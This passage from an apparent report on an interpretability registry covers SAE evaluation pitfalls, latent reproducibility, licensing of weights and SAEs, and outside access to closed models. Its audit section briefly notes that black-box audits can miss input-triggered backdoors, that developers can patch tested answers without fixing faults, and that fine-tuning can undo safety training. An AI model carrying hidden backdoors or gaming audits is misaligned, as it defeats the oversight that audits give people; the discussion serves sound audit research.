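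The third measure is about the effect on the model. A language model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers measure the loss of the normal model (L_model), the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation (L_SAE), and the loss when zeros replace it (L_zero). Then:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

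Suppose L_model is 2.4, L_SAE is 2.6 and L_zero is 12.4. The SAE recovers 9.8/10, or 98%, of the loss.

The score of 98% is so high because it compares the SAE with a ruined model. Gemma 3 has about 262,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and guessing among them at random gives a loss of about 12.5. A score of 0% therefore means the model has lost nearly everything it learned, and almost any reconstruction beats that. The increase in loss from 2.4 to 2.6 means the probability of the correct next token typically falls by 18%, because e^(−0.2) is 0.82. An SAE that raised the loss by twice as much would still score 96%. If researchers replaced the activation with its average instead of zeros, and the loss then rose only to 4.4, the original SAE would score 1.8/2, or 90%.

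A registry should publish the three losses so that users can make their own comparisons. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues report the increase in loss itself, which would be 0.2 here. They found that this increase was consistently larger for SAEs on the residual stream than for those on attention or MLP outputs, though the unexplained variance was about the same. A registry should therefore rank SAEs against others at the same kind of hook point and with similar L0, much as the PDB compares structures of similar resolution.

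One evaluation used 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens from the same unpublished mixture as Gemma 3's training text. A registry would need a public test set, but it could be just as small. Running the 27-billion-weight model once over that many tokens takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ operations, so three runs would take roughly 15 minutes on one GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

### Do better scores mean more useful SAEs?

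*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is the standard set of tests for SAEs. Its developers trained more than 200 SAEs in seven designs, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 from 20 to 1,000, and tested them on eight measures. These include loss recovered, scores for automatic labels, and several tasks that require an SAE to isolate a known concept. In one task, RAVEL, researchers edit latents to make the model place Paris in Japan, then check that it still gives French as the language spoken there.

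SAEs that reconstructed activations better did not reliably do better on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, in which nested parts of the dictionary are trained to work on their own, reconstructed activations less well than top-k SAEs but came first on five of the eight measures at typical L0. For most of the other designs, larger dictionaries improved reconstruction but separated concepts less well. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the measures into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary.

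An audit by one of SAEBench's developers later weakened part of this evidence. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed. The most stable measure, a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, varied by 0.2%, while one setting of the Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) test varied by 23%.

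TPP and a related test, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), had worse problems. In some settings, an SAE's scores on these tests fell during training, so an untrained SAE looked better than a trained one. Chanin also built artificial activations from known features so that he could construct a perfect SAE, and SCR ranked it below 11 of 35 trained ones. He recommends dropping both tests. They are two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs had come first, so the case against relying on reconstruction is weaker than it looked in 2025, though the other three still support it.

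Chanin's most important result for a registry is that few measures can reliably distinguish similar SAEs. He trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those seven were basic reconstruction measures. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed, so a public ranking of similar SAEs would mostly reflect noise.

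These tests also provide little evidence about whether an SAE is the right tool. Chanin cites studies in which ordinary probes and simple steering methods outperformed SAEs, so a user might do better with a probe than with even a highly ranked SAE.

### Labels, random directions and random models

Researchers score a label automatically by asking a language model to tell passages on which the latent is active from passages on which it isn't, using only the label. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 passages of each kind, and the score is the share the model classifies correctly.

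Labels that are too broad can score well on this test. If a latent responds only to contracts, the label "legal text" fits all 50 contracts, and few of the 50 random passages will be legal text. The label scores close to 100% even though the latent doesn't respond to statutes or court rulings.

Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE can score when it has learned very little. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2's 2-billion-weight model with some parts fixed at random values. In the "soft-frozen" version, each latent's direction could move only slightly from its random start, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The paper's headline comparison gives these scores:

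| Measure | Random baseline | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing accuracy | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| RAVEL editing score | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The "soft-frozen" directions aren't really random, so the result is less damning than it looks in the table. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, so up to 36% of its squared length can be learned. With completely frozen directions, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Probing scores barely fell, and in one setting they matched the trained SAE's 0.70. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will track a concept by chance.

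The same paper tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance. But top-k SAEs recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three designs recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common features. So even a correct calculation of explained variance doesn't show that the latents correspond to anything the model uses.

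A still harsher test is to train an SAE on an untrained language model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) did this with a randomly initialised GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and found that automatic labels could still get high scores, in agreement with a 2025 study they cite by Thomas Heap and colleagues. The labels may accurately describe which words activate a latent, since even a random network responds differently to different words, but they can't describe concepts the model learned in training.

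### How many latents come back

However, the share of latents that reappeared when the researchers retrained the SAE fell sharply on the random GPT-2. In the main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 top-k SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of the normal GPT-2. They counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%.

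The proportions depend on the design. These are the figures for three kinds of SAE at similar L0:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

In this table, the SAE with the best reconstruction is the least reproducible. More training doesn't solve the problem, since about 8% of the top-k latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. But removing the unstable latents barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, while removing far fewer stable latents did much more harm. Unstable latents also tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable latents.

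Other studies give very different numbers. Chanin cites a 2025 finding by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that SAEs trained from different seeds share only about 30% of their features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 92% of latents in SAEs with 512 latents, 87% in those with 4,096, and 55% in those with 32,768. Size may not explain the whole drop, because the largest SAEs also had twice as many active latents, which Gerasimov and colleagues found to increase instability. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) applied its own test to 640 latents from vision models. In its three settings, 50, 211 and 368 of them passed in all four other seeds.

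Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as shared only if matching by encoder and matching by decoder give the same partner, with a similarity above 0.7 both times. This rule is stricter than the one behind the 75%. The training data was also in the same order for all 96 SAEs, so a team that started from scratch might get fewer matches.

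A registry could choose one matching rule and ask depositors of important SAEs for two extra training runs. A latent with a 5% chance of recurring in any one run will match in both in only 1 in 400 cases, so two runs are enough to catch most of the unstable ones. The registry could then mark each latent as "found in both", "found in one" or "found in neither", much as the PDB flags individual parts of a molecule. These labels would be more useful to someone planning to build on a particular latent than an average for the whole dictionary.

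### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph describes a substitute model in which transcoders replace the MLPs, so the real model may work differently. Researchers usually test the graph by intervening on the real model. If the graph shows that a latent pushes the model towards an answer, they suppress that latent and check whether the answer becomes less likely by about the predicted amount. A deposited graph should come with the results of several such interventions, including failures.

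Aaron Mueller and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to compare methods for finding circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a task. MIB keeps the proposed circuit, replaces all other activations with ones from a different prompt, and measures how much of the model's behaviour remains at a range of circuit sizes. A separate part tests whether methods can locate a particular variable inside the model. In that test, SAE latents did no better than ordinary neurons. MIB ranks methods on a few fixed tasks, so its rankings don't show whether a graph for another prompt is accurate, but a registry could use the same procedure to test deposited graphs.

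Graphs may also depend on the exact wording of the prompt. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) compared the 20 most active latents before and after rewording a prompt. With transcoders for Gemma 2's 2-billion-weight model, about 14 or 15 of the 20, averaged over layers, stayed in the top 20 when one word was replaced with the most disruptive synonym they found. After a full paraphrase, nine or ten did. In their opening example, a request about growing a pathogen activates latents for the biological sense of "culture", but a reworded version activates latents for workplace culture.

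The transcoders aren't necessarily the cause, because the models are sensitive to wording too. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token 21% of the time. Still, a depositor who claims that a graph shows how a model handles a kind of question should include graphs for a few paraphrases.

### Errors in the software

All these scores depend on the software reading the right activations, and Chang had to retract papers because of one faulty program. Lin and his colleagues helped to fix errors that interp-engine's checks had found in other programs, but the announcement doesn't identify the errors, so researchers can't use it to tell whether their own results are affected. The comparison scripts are public, though, and Neuronpedia plans to rerun them periodically.

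Checks can also run every time a model loads. Dumas's library nnterp tests whether each component's output has the expected shape, whether attention weights add up to 1 and whether an intervention changes the result. On the day it came out, these tests caught the change in Hugging Face's Transformers library described in the previous section. Dumas calls them sanity checks and warns that subtle bugs may get through. A registry could add a stronger check by rerunning each deposit's test sample after every major software release and recording which versions still give the same result.

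### What a registry can certify

A protein crystal contains one arrangement of atoms, apart from some flexible parts, and its structure factors are measurements of that arrangement. Two competent groups with the same crystal should get nearly the same coordinates, and if they don't, they can usually tell from the measurements which group is wrong. An SAE, however, is one of many possible descriptions of the same activations, so two SAEs can contain different latents and fit equally well, with no further measurement to decide between them.

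Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example of how this happens, using 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but a latent for one of the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs had found the plane but divided it up differently. The unstable latents from different seeds in GPT-2 also lay in much the same region of the space. They do not claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model, but where it does, the question of which SAE has the true features may have no answer.

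So a registry shouldn't have one "validated" badge. It could use four levels, each with a limited meaning:

| Level | What happens | What users can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The registry checks the hashes, loads the file and reproduces the test sample | The file is the one described, and it works with the stated model and hook point |
| Recalculated scores | The registry measures L0, unexplained variance and the three losses on public text | The scores are correct and comparable with those of similar SAEs |
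| Robustness | The depositor or registry adds extra seeds and a random baseline | Particular latents recur, and the SAE beats one that has learned little |
| Replication | Another group repeats the experiment behind a published claim | The claim has survived one independent test |

The first two checks can be automatic and should apply to every SAE for an open-weight model. Because the registry then calculates its own scores, depositors have no reason to invent them. The registry has to take some provenance claims on trust. Reproducing the test sample confirms which model an SAE fits, but nobody can confirm which text it was trained on without repeating the training, so the record should attribute any claim about the training text to the depositor.

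No level certifies that a label is true. The registry can record which language model wrote the label "legal text", when it did so, and that the label correctly sorted 96 of 100 passages. If someone later finds that the latent doesn't activate on court rulings, the registry should show that result next to the label. The PDB makes such corrections difficult, because anyone who deposits a new model based on another group's data also needs a peer-reviewed paper about it. Terwilliger and Bricogne say that people rarely bother, and that crystallographers suffer from "PDB error fatigue", meaning that errors are easy to find but so tedious to fix that they learn to live with them. A registry could accept a counterexample to a label that is only a few sentences long, as long as it includes the passages and activations needed to check it.

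## Licences and ownership

Even an SAE that passes every quality check can be of little use if nobody has permission to copy it. An archive copies and distributes files, so it needs permission from everyone with rights in them. For an interpretability artefact, the rights holders may include the model's developer, the people who wrote the example texts and the company whose model generated the labels.

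### Who may have rights in a deposit

Suppose a researcher deposits an SAE for Gemma 3 27B with its labels, example texts and training code. The code is the easiest part to license because, apart from any libraries it uses, it belongs to the researcher or their employer. The SAE is also the researcher's work, but Google's terms for the model may put conditions on sharing it.

The example texts belong to whoever wrote the original web pages or books. A sentence or two beside a latent probably carries little risk, but the excerpts add up. An SAE with 16,384 latents and 50 excerpts of 100 tokens for each latent comes with about 82 million tokens of other people's writing.

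A text collection's licence may not show whether a registry can legally copy excerpts from it. The Pile, which developers have used to train many open models, has no declared licence, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026). The same study describes Books3, a set of 196,640 pirated books that circulated under an MIT label without the rights holders' permission. A registry can avoid copying such text by storing only each excerpt's position in a public dataset, as GLUScope does. But those positions are useless to anyone without a copy of the dataset, and a public dataset may be withdrawn, as Books3 was in 2023 when the Danish Rights Alliance forced its removal.

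Labels from a language model probably have no copyright owner, because copyright requires a human author. But the depositor may have agreed to a contract with the company that runs the model. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026) mentions that commercial providers have added terms restricting the use of outputs. Such terms matter most if someone later uses millions of labels to train a labelling model, so the record should name the model that produced the labels.

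### Copyright in weights

Courts have not settled whether developers own copyright in their models' weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that weights may fall outside copyright because the training process sets their values, and people only guide it by choosing the data. They distinguish weights from object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which copyright covers even though it is also a long list of numbers that nobody typed. They argue that a compiler makes object code from instructions that programmers wrote by hand, whereas weights don't clearly reflect any person's writing.

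If copyright does not protect model weights, a pure copyright licence on them has no effect. Developers would have to rely on contracts, which bind only people who agree to them. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to without giving users proper notice. The copyright problem also applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose weights are also produced by training. A researcher who releases an SAE on condition of attribution may be unable to enforce that condition legally.

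Authors and publishers raise the separate issue of whether the weights contain copies of the works in the training data. Under US law, a copy must be fixed in a material object from which someone can perceive or reproduce the work. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) concludes that the statute doesn't settle whether weights qualify. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court decided that weights can contain copies. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) disputes the technical basis for this view, arguing that extracting training text from a model doesn't necessarily show that the model contains a copy.

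Whether a model counts as a copy of the books it has memorised matters a great deal to an archive that hosts weights. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that if a model is a copy and fair use doesn't protect it, courts might order people to stop distributing it or even to destroy it. The amount of memorised text varies between models and between books, so a ruling on one model might not apply to another. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a much less likely target, since nobody can extract a passage of a novel from it without the model.

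### What the main licences allow

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the Hub in January 2026. Apache 2.0 covered 223 and MIT covered 63. Another 89 had custom licences that restrict use, such as Meta's Llama licences and the OpenRAIL family, and 17 were Gemma models with a separate use policy. OpenRAIL licences let people share and modify a model but forbid listed harmful uses. OpenMDW is a newer permissive licence that the Linux Foundation designed for whole model releases, including data and documentation.

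All six licences below let a registry host, alter and redistribute files, but under different conditions. Sublicensing means that a licensee grants their own licence to the next user.

| Licence and date | Conditions for hosting and redistributing | Conditions for altering | Sublicensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT (1980s) | Keep the licence text and copyright notice | None | Allowed |
| Apache 2.0 (2004) | Keep the licence text and notices | Mark changed files | Allowed |
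| OpenMDW-1.1 (May 2026) | Keep the licence text and notices | None | Not mentioned, but permission is "without restriction" |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M (August 2022) | Include the licence and bind recipients to its limits on use | Mark changed files | Allowed, with the same limits |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Include the agreement and a notice, and display "Built with Llama" | Follow Meta's use policy | Not mentioned |
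| Gemma terms (modified April 2026) | Include the agreement and a notice, and bind recipients to its limits on use | Mark changed files | Own terms allowed if they don't conflict with Google's |

Some less prominent licence clauses matter more to an archive than to an ordinary user. Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, giving people web access to a model counts as distribution, so a site where visitors can steer Gemma 3 in a browser has to comply even if nobody can download the model there. If Google terminates the agreement because of a breach, the other party must delete every copy of Gemma and of any "Model Derivative", which is a serious risk for an archive that has promised to keep files permanently.

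Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires distributors to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from the distribution, a term that a university's lawyers may refuse. It also requires a separate licence for any organisation whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 was released. This second requirement might affect a registry run by a very large technology company but would not affect a non-profit one.

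OpenMDW looks like the best fit for interpretability deposits. It covers copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights, and one licence can apply to an SAE, its labels and its code. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), from the licence's own website, counts 48 groups of models released under it by 12 groups of publishers. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation asked the Open Source Initiative, which certifies open-source licences, to approve version 1.1. Pamela Chestek, a lawyer on the review list, objected that licensors could end the licence on a whim and users might lose their whole business as a result.

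Developers also use different licences within one family of models. Gemma 3 is under Google's terms, but Gemma 4 has a separate licence, which *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) lists as Apache 2.0 for the model it used. The seven models in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of probes, have four sets of terms between them. Qwen2.5's 7-billion-parameter model is under Apache 2.0, while its 3-billion-parameter model is licensed for non-commercial use only. A registry that looked up licences by family name would get some of these wrong.

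### Is an SAE a derivative of its model?

If an SAE for Gemma 3 is a Model Derivative, whoever shares it has to pass on Google's agreement and limits on use. The terms define three kinds of derivative: modifications to Gemma, "works based on Gemma", and other machine-learning models made by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights, parameters, operations or output. The third kind counts only if the transfer is meant "to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma".

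An SAE is a machine-learning model that learns its directions from patterns in Gemma's activations. The definition mentions distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, using "intermediate data representations", and activations are such representations. An SAE for Gemma 3 also has little use without Gemma 3, so in ordinary English it is easy to call the SAE a work based on Gemma 3.

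The main opposing argument is that people don't train SAEs to do what Gemma does. An SAE can't write a sentence, and it contains none of Gemma's weights. If "works based on Gemma" covered everything made with Gemma's help, Google would not have needed to define separately which other models count.

CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, written for the image generator Stable Diffusion, has almost the same definition. It lists "activations" among the things transferred, where Google's lists "operations", but the condition about purpose is the same. So even a licence that mentions activations doesn't clearly cover SAEs.

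The narrower reading seems better for an ordinary SAE, but it is weaker for transcoders. Developers train a transcoder to imitate an MLP, and researchers who make attribution graphs replace all the MLPs with transcoders and want the result to behave like the original model. Saved activations probably count as "Output". The terms exclude Output from derivatives, and Google claims no rights in it.

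Meta's licence doesn't define "derivative works", so whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one would depend on copyright law and on whether weights have any copyright. Another clause is easier to apply. Anyone who uses Llama, or its "outputs or results", to train an AI model and then distributes that model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. Meta's *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* has the same clause. If an SAE is an AI model, the clause applies whether or not the SAE is a derivative. The names of Goodfire's two SAEs start with "Llama", though most people would name an SAE after its model anyway.

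Google published the first Gemma Scope SAEs in 2024 under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that requires attribution but doesn't limit use. Google owns whatever rights exist in Gemma, so it could choose any licence, and its choice doesn't show what outsiders may do. The description of dams2005's OLMo SAEs states no licence, which leaves other people without clear permission to copy them.

A cautious depositor can comply with the Gemma terms in case they apply, by including the agreement and the notice and binding users to Google's restrictions on use. A plain MIT licence would not be enough, because it does not impose those restrictions.

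### Missing and changed licences on the Hub

In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models on the Hub and found that more than half of the licence entries were empty. Chae and colleagues found an explicit licence for 85% of the 500 most-downloaded models. Popular models are evidently much better documented, but a registry would also receive many fine-tuned models and SAEs from people whose uploads get few downloads.

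Licences also change when people build on each other's models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licences differed in 14.98% of them. Some changes are harmless, such as a move from MIT to Apache 2.0. But when models under the Gemma terms changed licence, they most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which includes Google's limits on use.

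Ajibode and colleagues looked for licence conflicts along whole chains of derived models. They judged 34.8% of the licence patterns incompatible, most often because a non-commercial licence had changed to one that allows commercial use. This is a share of patterns, not models, so a rare sequence of licences counts as much as a common one. Filling in missing licences with a classifier raised the figure only to 36.8%.

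*Don't Trust the Label* follows 232,270 chains that run from a dataset through a model to an application on GitHub. In 62.3% of them, at least one step had no declared licence. Where every step declared a licence, permissive terms lasted through to the application in 95.1% of cases, but no category with stronger obligations did so in more than 7%. The popular text-matching model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is labelled Apache 2.0, although nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence and three require derivatives to keep the same terms.

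An earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), started from 1.6 million models and 364,000 datasets. It reports that 35.5% of steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. Both audits probably overstate the number of violations at this step. A program that downloads a Llama model when it runs doesn't distribute the model, so its author can usually put an MIT licence on the program's own code. Licence changes between parent and child models are more worrying for a registry, because a fine-tuned model normally contains its parent's weights in altered form.

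A correct label may not be enough to comply with a licence, because MIT and Apache 2.0 require people who share a file to include the licence text. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that this text was missing for 95.8% of 4,077 models with permissive labels. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications on GitHub. A registry could fix most of these omissions by adding the text automatically when a depositor picks a licence from a menu, and by asking for the copyright holder's name.

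### Why the PDB can use CC0

Staff at RCSB PDB confirm that all PDB data are under CC0 1.0. People who apply CC0 to their work dedicate it to the public domain, giving up their copyright and related rights as far as the law allows. Anyone can download the whole archive, combine it with other data and sell the result without checking the terms of each of the 260,000 entries. Scientists still cite the structures they use out of professional habit, although CC0 does not require it.

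Crystallographers gave up little by agreeing to CC0. Atomic coordinates describe a natural object, and copyright doesn't protect facts, so they may never have had much copyright to waive. When they felt that a structure belonged to the people who solved it, their concern was priority, which hold periods protected, and they got credit through the paper. A drug company could still patent a molecule it had designed using a structure, because CC0 doesn't waive patent rights.

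Depositors of crystal structures also had nobody else's terms to pass on, because their own laboratories had grown the crystals. An SAE is usually trained on a model that belongs to another organisation, such as Google or Meta, and the depositor can waive their own rights in the SAE but not that organisation's.

For a company that trains language models, the weights may be the product. Meta's 700-million-user clause keeps its largest competitors from using Llama without its permission, and CC0 would remove that clause and all the licence's limits on harmful use. Not all developers care about such controls. Google and Alibaba have released recent models under Apache 2.0, which gives up nearly as much as CC0 does. Researchers who train SAEs on those models are in a similar position to crystallographers, and a registry could reasonably ask them for CC0. It could ask for CC0 on all records, because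 a record only describes a file.

### Three workable policies

The simplest policy is to accept only deposits with permissive licences. It suits a small registry without a lawyer, and it covers Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and OLMo. But only 61.4% of the models in Chae and colleagues' sample had permissive licences. The policy would exclude fine-tuned Llama models and, on a cautious reading, third-party SAEs for Gemma 3. The registry would also have to check where each deposit came from, since a permissive label may be wrong.

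A registry can accept more deposits if it keeps the terms with each record and checks them against the lineage. For example, if someone deposits a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model with an MIT label, the software would follow the "fine-tuned from" arrow to Gemma 3, find Google's terms and prompt the depositor to correct the label before the files go public. For an SAE, it would follow the "trained on the activations of" arrow and add a warning that the model's terms may apply. The record should include a dated copy of those terms, because Google reserves the right to update its *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which the Gemma terms incorporate.

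These checks need reliable lineage records, which the Hub doesn't provide. The field for a model's parent is optional and unverified, according to *modelDNA* (2026), which cites an estimate that more than 60% of models have no documented parent. Its software compares samples of the weights to find likely parents. *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as worse than a missed match, so a registry should use such results to question depositors rather than to reject their files.

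The third policy is to register a file without hosting it. Because the registry doesn't copy the weights or the SAE, it needs no permission to do so, and it can list models whose licences are missing, disputed or too burdensome. However, if the original disappears, the registry has no copy. For a fine-tuned model with an unclear licence, the registry could publish the record and the file's hash immediately, and ask the owner for permission to keep a copy while the owner is still easy to reach.

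## Including models whose weights are not public

A registry can list a file that it isn't allowed to host, but most of the strongest language models have no public file to list. Their developers offer access through a website or a programming interface (API) and keep the weights and activations private. A registry of open deposits would therefore mostly describe weaker systems.

Interpretability research has also lagged behind the best open models. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) looked up the MMLU score of the largest open model in each of 184 interpretability papers. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, although much better open models came out during that time. Researchers probably used weaker models because very large ones are hard to run.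 The survey ends in 2024, and groups such as Goodfire have since studied a model with a trillion weights. But in late 2026 Barez and colleagues still describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

A developer that releases a model's weights gives its competitors a product that was expensive to make and is easy to copy. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model to undo its safety training, and the developer can't recall the copies. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists theft of intellectual property and misuse among developers' concerns about outside access. It treats the effect of each form of access on these risks as an open research question, so neither supporters nor opponents of wider access can point to good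 measurements.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out what outsiders lose. They distinguish five kinds of access:

| Access | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs |
| Grey-box | See some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens |
| De facto white-box | Read activations, calculate gradients and fine-tune the model, without being able to copy the weights |
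| White-box | Do all of this and copy the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Examine training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results |

A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so black-box auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. Auditors with gradient access can calculate which changes to a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful answer. Black-box auditors also can't separate the model from the filters around it, so a refusal may show only that a filter worked. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

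Google took the opposite position in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over a draft of the AI Act. It claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Some of them also have an interest in the matter. Three worked at Apollo Research, which audits models, and David Bau helped create NNsight, a tool for studying model internals.

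*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for black-box tests. They work on any kind of model, auditors can repeat them cheaply, and the results show how the system behaves. But the paper recommends black-box access as a minimum, so it doesn't contradict Casper and colleagues, whose argument is strongest for gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning, where success is easy to recognise. Their argument is weaker for interpretability, because access to activations doesn't solve the problems with SAE scores and labels.

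### Publishing the findings only

Anthropic published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku but not the model's weights or the transcoders used to produce the graphs. Sharing only the graphs is the least open way to contribute to a registry. Outsiders can read them, judge whether the written explanations fit them, and query the model for as long as Anthropic offers it.

Queries can disprove an explanation more easily than they can confirm it. Suppose a graph shows that a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas by first activating latents for Texas. Anyone can replace Dallas with Houston and check that the answer is still Austin. But a model that had memorised a capital for each city would pass the same test. Only the developer can tell the two apart, by suppressing the Texas latents and seeing whether the answer changes.

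Outsiders also can't tell how many graphs a team drew before choosing the ones it published. A registry could ask for the full list of prompts, the results of every intervention and the exact version of the model. The version matters because a developer can change the model behind a product name.

### Releasing the method on open models

A developer can also publish its tools and demonstrate them on someone else's open model. Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a library for making attribution graphs, which at first supported only selected models. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that circuit-tracer now supports any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library, once the user writes a simple mapping of the model's parts.

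Anthropic took the same approach with its natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for Gemma and Llama, and published the code for training more. According to Lin and Chanin, each user of Neuronpedia's free API can make 120 requests an hour for up to 16 tokens each, or 1,920 tokens an hour. Users can also edit the model's side of a conversation, for example by changing "cat" to "dog", and read the description at the changed word. This is a simple way to check the description for mistakes, because users know what the text says.

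Outsiders have already found some uses and limits of NLAs. Neuronpedia's staff took the verbaliser, the half of an NLA that writes descriptions of activations, and gave it the directions of SAE latents instead. It produced passable labels for some of them. The staff then gave the reconstructor a latent's existing label and compared its output with the latent's direction. The scores were almost always very bad. Lin and Chanin say they don't know why the first experiment sometimes works, and ask for volunteers to study it properly.

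Experiments like these test the method, but they can't confirm what Anthropic found with it inside Claude.

### Running outsiders' experiments remotely

In remote execution, researchers send an experiment to a computer that holds the model and get back only the results. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research computing project, already does this for open models, using the NNsight library.

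Researchers write ordinary code that reads or changes a model's activations. NNsight records the steps as an intervention graph instead of running them immediately. The graph is a list of operations, connected to the model by getters, which copy values out of its calculation, and setters, which put new values in. NDIF inserts these operations into the calculation of a model that is already loaded, runs the model, and returns the values the researcher marked for saving.

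Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example in which a researcher prompts Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with "The truth is the". The researcher sets the activations of three layer-16 neurons to 10 at the last token and saves the model's output. The predicted next word becomes "lie". The code is about ten lines long, and changing one setting runs the experiment on NDIF instead of the researcher's own computer.

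An experiment can't use a value from a later layer to change an earlier one during the same run, because the later value doesn't exist yet. Apart from that, researchers can do almost anything they could do locally, including calculating gradients and training small networks on the activations.

NDIF saves GPU memory mainly by running many people's experiments on one loaded copy of a model at the same time. At two bytes per weight, a model with 405 billion weights takes up 810 gigabytes, so it needs at least eleven 80-gigabyte GPUs just to load. On an ordinary university cluster, every research group would have to load its own copy.

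In April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* listed Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. NDIF also offered to load other models on demand, including training checkpoints. Another NDIF page mentions smaller Llama 3.1 models and DeepSeek-R1 models, and NDIF offers a free access key there. Neuronpedia runs NNsight on its own site for gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. All of these models have downloadable weights, so NDIF has shown that remote execution works technically, but not that developers of closed models will agree to it.

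NNsight gives experiments access to a model's parameters as well as its activations, so a developer that keeps its weights private would have to limit what an experiment can return. Researchers also need to know the names and sizes of the model's parts, which the developer may consider secret. The 34 standard hook points in Neuronpedia's interp-engine could hide some of these details, but researchers would still see how many numbers each activation contains.

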